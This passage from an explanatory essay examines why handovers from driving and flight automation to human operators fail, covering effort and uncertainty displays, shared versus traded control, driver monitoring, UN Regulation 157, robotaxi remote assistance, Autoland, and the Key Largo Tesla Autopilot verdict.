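But inattention does not explain why the same failure keeps recurring with different companies' systems, even when the operator is a trained employee. The warnings were also less informative than the manufacturers' answer implies. In its manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but not that the cruise control would not respond to stationary cars when traveling above 65 mph. Ford's statement about equipment failures is consistent with the criticism of its design, because the cruise control worked as Ford intended. The cars' checks on drivers could also give false reassurance.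 Drivers who crashed on Autopilot had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, and Ford's system classed the San Antonio driver as attentive.

Critics reply that such inattention was predictable. The NTSB's Tempe report cites research on how reliable automation makes the people supervising it complacent. Uber had direct evidence of this risk because it had already caught operators using their phones. This predictability explains why the pattern repeated, and it points to something a manufacturer can change in every car at once.

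Many people use their phones while driving, or drive after drinking, in cars without automation, and neither agency measured how much of the inattention the automation had caused. We cannot know whether the Philadelphia driver would have crashed without it. Even if some drivers will predictably look away, a particular driver may still have been able to look up.

Neither account fully covers the accidental switch-offs, in which drivers acted but ended up in a mode they had not intended, and neither covers attentive drivers who wait because they expect the car to respond. The design explains these cases better than the driver's character does.

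The two accounts are compatible, and the NTSB used both when it named the driver's failure as the probable cause and the company's decisions as contributing factors. But the manufacturers' answer is a weak defence of the design. If a system is safe only when drivers keep watching, its designers need evidence that drivers will do so, and a warning in the manual doesn't provide it. A Florida jury faced the separate question of how to divide the legal blame in a case over a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo.

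### Software that learns and changes

The rules that mattered in Tempe and San Antonio were at least easy to state. Engineers had programmed the Tempe car to hold off braking for one second, and the San Antonio car to ignore stationary vehicles when it was travelling above 65 mph. They could have told the operators about these rules, and investigators could find the rules afterwards.

Since 2024, Tesla's FSD has relied much more on a neural network that learns to drive from recorded examples. Such a network may handle situations that no engineer wrote a rule for, but its limits are not written in code or as numbers that a manual could quote, so engineers have to find them by testing. They can often say only that the system fails more in certain conditions, such as low sun. Using such a network also undermines the formal check that Degani and Heymann proposed for displays, because an analyst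 cannot list all of a large network's relevant internal states and the events that move it between them.

The visibility investigation shows why a fixed rule for switching FSD off in fog could fail. The car has to recognise the fog through the same cameras that the fog impairs. If it doesn't, the driver may get no warning and has to guess how well the cameras can see.

Remote updates can also change the automation's limits overnight, while the car looks the same. Uber ran its own simulation of the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. According to the NTSB, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which avoided the crash in the simulation. The change was an improvement, but an operator who had learned what the old version could do would have been wrong about the new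 one. An update can also make some situations worse.

A driver's experience with the software therefore goes out of date. Suppose a driver has watched one version stop correctly at 100 red lights. If each stop is an independent trial, the driver can be 95% confident only that the software fails at fewer than about 3% of lights. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 correct stops. After an update that changes how the car responds to lights, the old observations no longer guarantee anything about the new version.

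A manufacturer can collect this evidence much faster than a driver can, by testing each version in simulation and on a large fleet. Remote updates let it correct a fault in millions of cars without a visit to a workshop, but regulators have to assess software that keeps changing. After the Autopilot recall, Tesla released further updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not made them part of the recall. Release notes can list new features for the driver, but not every situation in which the car will now behave differently, because the engineers do not know them all.

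## What support makes a takeover workable, and can it be avoided?

Takeovers fail for different reasons, so different failures need different remedies. A display can reveal a hidden task, but it can't stop a motor from pulling on the steering wheel while the driver is turning it. If the driver has fallen asleep, neither improving the display nor reducing the motor's force will help.

### Showing effort and uncertainty

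One remedy for a hidden task is an effort display, which shows how much of its available correction the automation is using. On Flight 006, it would have shown the autopilot using about 30% when the engine failed completely, and all of it a minute later. The captain was already watching the airspeed, so an effort bar beside the airspeed display might have revealed the problem, though not its cause. Norman wanted this kind of feedback.

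An uncertainty display does the same for what the automation detects. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took over faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less. They apparently used the display to decide when they needed to watch the road. That could work well at Level 3 but would be dangerous at Level 2, where the driver has to watch the whole time.

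Such displays also create work for drivers. When Alexander Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number, drivers took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse at the search task they were doing while the car drove itself. A display can also show only the uncertainty that the software calculates. If the software classifies a lorry as a bridge with high confidence, the display will show low uncertainty.

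In a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display describing the icing, and nine had a display telling them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those without any aid, especially if the display gave instructions. Designers who can't guarantee accuracy should therefore prefer displays that describe the problem and let the pilot choose the response.

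Warnings before a compensation limit involve a similar compromise. A lower threshold gives the operator more time but produces more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lane centring reaches its limit on 10 of every 10,000 bends. A system that warns drivers on 95% of those bends and on 2% of the others will give about 10 correct warnings and 200 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Bainbridge wanted alarms for any rare event that operators must notice quickly, even "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but she warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse them. A quiet effort display that makes a sound only near the limit may avoid some of these problems.

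### Gradual transfer and shared control

When the driver's steering is coupled to the car's, one remedy is to transfer control gradually. Suppose a lane-centring motor is holding the wheel with a torque of 3 newton metres halfway round a bend. If the motor switches off at once, the driver must immediately supply all 3 newton metres, or the wheel will swing back towards the centre. If it fades out over 4 seconds, the driver has to add only 0.75 newton metres each second and can feel the load growing. At 108 km/h, the car travels 120 metres in those 4 seconds, so the fade has to begin while the automation can still steer, and it can't help after a sudden, complete failure.

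Shared control avoids this abrupt change by keeping the driver involved throughout. In one form, haptic shared control, a motor adds force to the steering wheel or accelerator, and the driver can follow that force or push against it without switching the system off. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

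In routine driving, the benefit is small. In another simulator study that de Winter and his co-authors cite, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 cm from the middle of the lane without assistance and 7.4 cm with shared steering. But with shared steering they also drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. With the same braking, a car at the higher speed needs about 15% more distance to stop, which could easily outweigh an improvement of 1.3 cm. The researchers prevented the increase in speed by weakening the steering force above a set speed.

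### Driver monitoring

Neither remedy works if the driver is asleep or absorbed in a phone. Monitoring systems detect signs of this with a camera, or indirectly through the force on the steering wheel, and then give increasingly strong warnings. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) compared the systems that carmakers sold around 2017. Tesla's had the most stages. It beeped 15 seconds after the first visual warning, began to slow the car after 30 seconds and switched on the hazard lights after 37. At 110 km/h, a car travels 1.1 km in 37 seconds. Infiniti's system appeared to have no such warnings.

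Drivers respond to these warnings, but they also learn how to satisfy them. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who had each used a Tesla for a month. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 3 miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to notice. Most drivers responded within a few seconds, and over time they learned how long they could wait before a warning escalated. The warnings changed their behaviour without necessarily making them watch the road more. Tesla's 2023 recall has the same weakness, because it relied largely on stronger warnings.

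Cameras can measure attention more directly, but a poor rule can waste this advantage, as when BlueCruise counted a 0.2-second glance as enough. In the Volvo experiments, some attentive drivers saw the obstacle and waited for the car to act, and even a perfect camera would not have identified them.

### Practice

Practice can restore some lost skill quickly. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people learned to keep a model aircraft level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. After a break of one or two years, they performed worse for about 15 minutes and then recovered. This is encouraging for pilots who can practise before a flight, but of little use to those who must take over during one. In 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit.

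Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise in a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Annemarie Landman and colleagues found some support for this in 2018. Airline pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised the same problems in a predictable way.

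Ordinary drivers rarely get either kind of practice. They might learn the limits of their car by experiencing failures, and de Winter and his co-authors cite an experiment in which people braked later if the automation had always worked than if it had failed half the time. But Bainbridge thought that operators would stop trusting automation that was deliberately made to fail more often, and on a public road such failures could also cause a crash.

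### Interdependence analysis

A designer could add all of these remedies and still leave out the information that matters at a particular moment. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for identifying that information. (This is Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher, not the Johnson who reported the simulated arrivals at Los Angeles.) In its interdependence analysis, the designer first lists the tasks and the abilities each one requires, then asks who could perform each task and who could help.

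The answers are colour-coded. For the performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means only partly able, and red means unable. For a helper, green means that the help would improve efficiency, yellow means that it would improve reliability, orange means that the performer cannot manage without it, and red means that the helper can contribute nothing. The method therefore covers both useful and essential help.

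The designer then works out what each party needs in order to support the other:

- **Observability:** each can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and of the situation.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The lane-centring system from the earlier example can produce at most 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h towards a bend with a radius of 250 metres, which would require 3.6 m/s². If a map shows the bend when it is 200 metres ahead, there are 6.7 seconds before the car reaches it.

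| Task | Who can do it? | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the lane lines | Car, not fully reliably (yellow); driver can help (yellow) | Driver sees how clearly the camera detects the lines | Driver knows what the car will do if it loses them | Driver can take over early |
| Compare the bend with the steering limit | Car (green); driver does not know the limit (red) | Driver sees how much steering capacity the bend requires | Driver learns when the limit will be reached | Car warns; driver can slow down |
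| Reduce speed | Either (green) | Car detects braking; driver sees that the car is slowing | Each knows whether the other will brake | Driver can brake harder or overrule the car |
| Steer round the bend at 108 km/h | Car only in part (orange); driver must help (orange) | Driver feels the motor's force; car detects hands on the wheel | Driver knows when the force will fade | Driver can steer without a sudden switch-off |

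The third row offers a way to avoid the takeover. The system can steer round this bend at up to about 98 km/h, so the car can slow down instead of handing over. With gentle braking of 2 m/s², this takes about 40 metres and less than 1.5 seconds. A designer who considered only who should steer might have built a louder takeover request instead. If the driver controls the speed, the car could ask them to slow down, but they would need to know that the automated steering depends on speed.

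The method does not require showing everything, and Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. They developed the method for robots and used it in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition with 26 teams run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their team came first, but the competition compared whole robot systems, not design methods. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* later extended the method to include trust, and its evaluation consisted of expert interviews and a focus group on search and rescue. This is thin evidence that the method can prevent failed takeovers in cars, but its questions are useful even if the full procedure does not work.

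### Should driver and car share control or trade it?

A human and a machine trade control when they perform the same task at different times, and share control when they perform it together. Most takeovers in driving experiments are trades. Abbink argues for sharing, de Winter argues for trading, and Petermeijer tries to resolve their disagreement.

Abbink argues that trading control produces the familiar problems of automation, such as lost awareness, lost skill and excessive trust. Trading works in aviation because airlines select and train pilots, who work in pairs and usually have more time. Drivers have none of these advantages. With shared control, they feel what the automation is doing, notice its limits and can respond with fast reflexes when it fails. Their corrections also give the automation information about what they want. Abbink accepts that trading becomes the better choice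 once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility for it.

De Winter replies that sharing control brings little benefit in tasks such as lane keeping, where machines already outperform people, and still allows human error. The forces on the steering wheel can be too weak to feel, so drivers may not know whether the system is on. They can also oppose what the driver wants. If the car begins to overtake and the driver prefers to stay in the lane, both will pull on the wheel, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. In a survey, people who had driven commercially available cars reported trusting lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control.

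De Winter's most striking evidence is a simulator experiment on emergency steering around a pedestrian. In the traded version, the steering wheel was disconnected, so drivers could not interfere. He calculates what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in 1%:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
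| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

These figures imply that, even when the automation steered correctly, drivers collided about 5% of the time with strong guidance and more than 20% of the time with weak guidance. The result supports fully automatic action in a brief emergency but is less informative about an ordinary drive. The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out needless swerves when there is no emergency, which a driver with a connected wheel could resist. Abbink also excludes emergency systems from the debate because they do things a driver can't do alone. De Winter considers this an unfair way to remove his best example.

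Petermeijer finds selective evidence on both sides of the debate between shared and traded control. Little evidence shows that holding the wheel keeps a driver mentally engaged, and holding it did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments. But when he and colleagues compared the two approaches on a test track, with the same algorithm steering close past a parked car, drivers preferred shared control even though they felt the wheel push back when they corrected its path. Under traded control, correcting the path switched the automation off.

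Petermeijer's proposed answer depends on how predictable the surroundings are. Trading control suits structured roads, where the car can warn the driver early and bring itself to safety if necessary. Sharing control suits more complex conditions, where nobody can predict how much time the driver will have. In very complex traffic, the driver may have to drive manually. His graph of these conditions is hypothetical, but the reasoning fits the takeover experiments, in which short time budgets led to more mistakes. By this standard, hands-free Level 2 driving is a poor compromise, because it trades control without guaranteeing an early warning or a safe stop.

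### When should a system not demand a takeover?

Researchers seldom recommend removing the supervising role altogether. In the survey by Cabrall and colleagues, fewer than about 5% of the studies did so, while around 70% or more recommended helping operators understand the automation or the situation.

Bainbridge based her answer on the cost of stopping and the speed of the failure:

| Situation | Response |
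|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can safely be left for several minutes | A person may work out what is happening and shut it down |
| There is some time, but not enough for a full diagnosis | A well-practised person buys time; automation handles any actions they cannot fit in |
| Failure takes only a few seconds and gives no earlier warning | Respond automatically, "whatever the investment needed" |

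She concluded that nobody should build a process that can fail quickly if both a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Uber got this wrong with its test car by switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and relying on the operator. On Flight 4184, the ailerons moved almost to their limit in half a second, faster than any pilot could be expected to respond, so by Bainbridge's rule the remedy had to be in the aircraft's design or in avoiding the ice. The rule is harder to apply when automatic action is itself risky. Braking for a false alarm can cause a crash, so someone has to decide how reliable the automatic system must be.

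### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

Level 3 cars apply a version of this rule by continuing to drive during the takeover and stopping if nobody responds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without supervision on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

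Its "transition demand" is a takeover request with rules attached:

1. The system issues the demand as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected condition it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop the car before that point.
2. It keeps driving, and any film or game on the car's own screen stops.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, the demand becomes more insistent.
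4. If the driver has not taken over, a minimal-risk manoeuvre begins, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. The car switches on its hazard lights and stops, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². If the car does not slow down earlier, a planned handover must begin at least 524 metres before the point where it has to stop. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres. An obstacle may appear much closer than this, so the system must also brake or steer by itself in an emergency.

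The regulation also compensates for lost readiness and coupled control. The car must check at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it has not confirmed two within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. When the driver switches the system off, the design must ensure that they are in control of the steering, for instance by detecting their hands on the wheel.

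Severe failures, such as a loss of power, are an exception. The car may then begin stopping immediately, but it might be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements. The driver remains the backup for the failures that leave the least time to take over.

### Why are carmakers dropping Level 3?

These protections have not produced a successful product in Europe or the United States. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, at first for use in traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware.

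The revised S-Class arrived this year without Drive Pilot. According to the Czech Auto.cz report *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admits that the system came too early and was too restricted to be much use to customers. Mercedes-Benz is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h, but has given no date.

BMW's Level 3 system worked only up to 60 km/h and cost €6,000. Its Level 2 replacement in the 7 Series was expected to cost about €1,450 and allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*. Stellantis has shelved its Level 3 system before selling it, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). By contrast, China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December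 2025, for designated roads and at up to 50 and 80 km/h.

The handover is one reason for the retreat from Level 3. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* points out that a car that must keep driving safely for several seconds after finding a problem is difficult to build, and that the manufacturer may be liable during those seconds. Level 2 avoids this expense by requiring the driver to be ready immediately, which makes the takeover harder.

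Regulators are also preparing for cars that never require a human to take over. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, including vehicles without driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). These cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor their performance after they go on sale.

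### A stopped car can be a hazard

A car that stops by itself spares the driver a takeover but may endanger someone else. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be its current lane if it can't change lanes. The Honda in San Antonio was stationary in a middle lane when a Ford on BlueCruise hit it at 75 mph. A Level 3 car that stops in a similar place could become the kind of obstacle that a Level 2 car does not brake for.

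Stopping safely also requires the automation to identify correctly what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over to reduce the risk, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse.

### Robotaxis still need people

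Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, but they can request help from remote staff. Waymo's staff usually answer questions or suggest a path rather than steer, and the car continues to drive itself. This is much easier than an emergency takeover because the car can normally wait for the answer. In February 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

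The arrangement works as long as the cars do not all need help at once. If each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fleet keeps an average of 25 people busy. If each car asks four questions an hour, it needs 100 people, and with only 70 on duty the queue keeps growing. A similar overload happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but some asked for confirmation first. The surge in requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

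Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, find that even ships without a crew rely on people ashore when automation fails, and that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Moving the operator off the vehicle therefore does not remove the need for a takeover, and it makes the operator dependent on sensors and a data link.

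### Landing without a pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot pull over, so the equivalent of a minimal-risk manoeuvre is an automatic landing. Airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, but pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and supervise the landing. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in a small aircraft in 2020, handles these steps too. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can activate automatically if the pilot seems incapacitated. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts the plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

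Autoland made its first real emergency landing near Denver on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure, and the system switched itself on. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. According to the operator, they decided to leave the system in control because the situation was complicated and might get worse. The aircraft landed safely, but its automatic radio message wrongly reported an incapacitated pilot.

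This case reverses the usual takeover, because the automation took control from capable people, who could have taken it back but did not have to. One success can't establish how reliable the system is, and the system depends on an aircraft that still flies normally. Automatic landing would have been little help on Flight 4184, where the autopilot could not hold the ailerons, or on Flight 447 while the airspeed readings were wrong. Airbus has tested automatic emergency diversion and landing on an A350, but no airline uses a system like Autoland in place of its pilots.

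### Could airliners fly with fewer pilots?

Manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly a long-haul airliner during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A 2025 study for the agency concluded that, with present cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The same objection applies even more strongly to flying with one pilot throughout.

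The risks described in the study include a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill unnoticed, and the loss of a colleague who cross-checks each action. The resting pilot is a weak backup because people are often groggy after waking, sometimes for half an hour. On Flight 447, the captain returned from a rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had less than three minutes to understand the situation.

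EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews, but the cockpit would first have to detect an incapacitated pilot and take over more of the second pilot's work. An automatic landing system could land the plane if the pilot were incapacitated. It is harder to replace a colleague who notices a wrong mode or a falling airspeed, although human colleagues sometimes miss these too. All three pilots on Flight 1951 missed the falling speed until the stick shaker went off.

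## Who is responsible when a takeover was unrealistic?

When automation performs a task, it has the authority, but the operator often keeps the responsibility. David Woods described this in the 1980s as a double bind, because operators are held responsible both when they let the machine make a mistake and when they overrule it and it was right. To choose well, the operator must know when the machine is wrong, which is difficult when the relevant tasks are hidden. A driver who brakes before every red light in case the car doesn't is safe but gains little from the automation, while one who waits to see what the car will do may have less than two seconds left to react.

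In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators tend to absorb the blame for failures they could barely influence. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although confusing displays had contributed to those errors.

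The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. But the NTSB's findings suggest that she could have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road, so she had more influence over the outcome than Elish's argument assumes. The Lion Air pilots had much less, yet the Indonesian investigators mostly criticised design, certification and maintenance. Elish's cases show that operators can become scapegoats, but they don't establish how often this happens.

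### Was the harm foreseeable?

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla denied any moral or legal liability. It said the driver knew that Autopilot was imperfect and could have crashed only by not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply with an argument about foreseeability, the legal idea that people can be liable for harm they could reasonably have expected. They take their test from the legal scholar Mark Grady. A designer may be liable if scientists already knew, at the time of the accident, of a systematic relationship between such accidents and a precaution the designer had not taken. Applied to Level 2 cars, the argument runs as follows:

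1. Drivers who are supposed to supervise the automation fail to take over in time, and people die.
2. The designers could have taken a precaution, namely to design the automation around what drivers can do and to support them during a takeover.
3. Research going back to Fitts's report of 1951 had already linked failures of this kind to designs that rely on a person to monitor a machine.
4. The accidents were therefore foreseeable, and the drivers were not the only ones to blame.

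The third step is the most open to challenge, because research showing that people monitor poorly does not establish which precaution an engineer should take, and much of it came from laboratories and cockpits. The argument became stronger in 2017, when the NTSB, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash, recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged.

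Even then, foreseeability is only part of a legal claim. Someone suing over a product's design generally also has to prove that the design was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury. The conclusion that drivers were not solely to blame also doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the manufacturer.

### What do the driving levels leave out?

Canellas and Haga blame the levels of driving automation for encouraging such designs. The levels' names, such as "partial", "conditional" and "full", describe how much the automation does, but not how the driver and the car should keep each other informed or help each other. At Level 2, the driver gets every task that the system does not perform, an approach called leftover allocation. Canellas and Haga object that this assumes the remaining tasks form a coherent job that a person can do.

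They also point out that manufacturers assign the levels based on what they intend a feature to do, not on test results. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 report that introduced levels of automation, has since said he never meant them as a prescription for design. He named the driving levels as an example of levels that do not suit their purpose.

SAE International replies in the standard itself that the document provides a classification and "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since nothing in the standard prevents a manufacturer from giving a Level 2 car an effort display, a gradual transfer of control or early warnings. But others have used the levels for more than classification. NHTSA adopted them as its official categories, and when Canellas and Haga wrote, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed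 without formal regulation.

Manufacturers can also reply that drivers agree to supervise. This matters because someone who accepts a safety task and then neglects it has done something wrong. However, agreeing to monitor does not make a person better at it, and the agreement covers only what the driver was told. Drivers who accepted Ford's general warnings did not accept the unstated rule about stationary cars at high speed. Pedestrians and people in other cars were not part of the agreement.

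### The Key Largo crash

A Florida court has weighed these arguments. On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing near it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching down for it.

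The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims could go to trial, sets out what the two sides agreed on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which affected several functions:

| Function | While McGee pressed the accelerator |
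|---|---|
| Automatic steering | Stayed on |
| 45 mph limit | Suspended until McGee released the pedal |
| Braking by the cruise control | A message said it would not brake; the two sides disputed whether Autopilot still controlled speed |
| Automatic emergency braking | The two sides disputed whether it was still available |

The driver's and the car's tasks were therefore coupled. By controlling the speed, McGee changed how the car would respond to an obstacle, while the car kept steering as before. The message about braking was purely visual and appeared 66 seconds before the crash. The next alert, also visual, came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot aborted.

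The plaintiffs (Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo) called the car's systems "highly interdependent" and the relationship between them "opaque". Their expert Mary Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. A driver had little chance of working this out on the road if an expert who had studied the car's data could not.

But McGee did not need to understand any of this to stop. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. A takeover was realistic for a driver who was watching the road, but it was harder to say whether Tesla could realistically expect him to be watching.

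McGee's own evidence was mixed on who was responsible. He accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign, but he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from a second lockout. For the last 20 seconds before the crash, the sensor in the steering wheel registered his hands.

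The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, thought that a prompt warning or automatic braking would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. According to Cummings's report, the detected stop sign was 61 metres ahead, or 2.2 seconds away at 62 mph. If the car could not have warned McGee any earlier, a warning alone would probably have come too late, because drivers with the 5-second budget in Gold and colleagues' experiment took about 2.1 seconds to brake. If the car itself had braked hard, at 8 m/s², it would have stopped in about 48 metres.

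### How did the jury divide the fault?

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored the driver poorly, and failed to warn or brake. The owner's manual said automatic steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane rural road. The first two alleged defects correspond to recommendations the NTSB made in 2017, two years before the crash. This is very close to the test Canellas and Haga proposed, because an investigator had already linked a specific missing precaution to a similar accident.

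Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Predictable misuse therefore does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. Tesla argued that, under SAE International's guidance, the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system. Judge Beth Bloom answered that a driver's discretion cannot always be the only safeguard. Tesla's cars did limit that discretion in some ways, blocking the automatic steering when a door was open or the driver's seat belt was unfastened.

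In August 2025, the jury found McGee, the driver, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury set the victims' compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.57 million, according to the CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla*. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million, even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver.

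In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Emergency braking systems were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, not the side of one parked off the road. The software that had detected the Tahoe was running in a "shadow mode" that collected data but could not brake. Making it brake for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms. Tesla also said that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, used maps to restrict where the system worked.

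These points are a good defence against the claim that the car should have braked. They are less convincing on the other two alleged defects, because the Cadillac showed that restricting the system by location was possible, and Tesla acknowledged that four models monitored drivers with cameras. Tesla also appeals to SAE International's guidance, but if that standard imposes no requirements, complying with it is little evidence that a design is safe.

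Tesla's best argument concerns causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that drivers without it also run that stop sign. Nobody can know what he would have done in an ordinary car, but the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, and an injury can legally have several causes.

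Other cases may end differently. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla had been dismissed or settled before trial, and that Tesla had refused to settle this one for $60 million. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, finding that the features were state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom did not follow that decision, because she had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it.

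Such cases also depend on data that the manufacturer holds. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without such data, an operator may be unable to prove what the automation did.

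### Where does the appeal stand?

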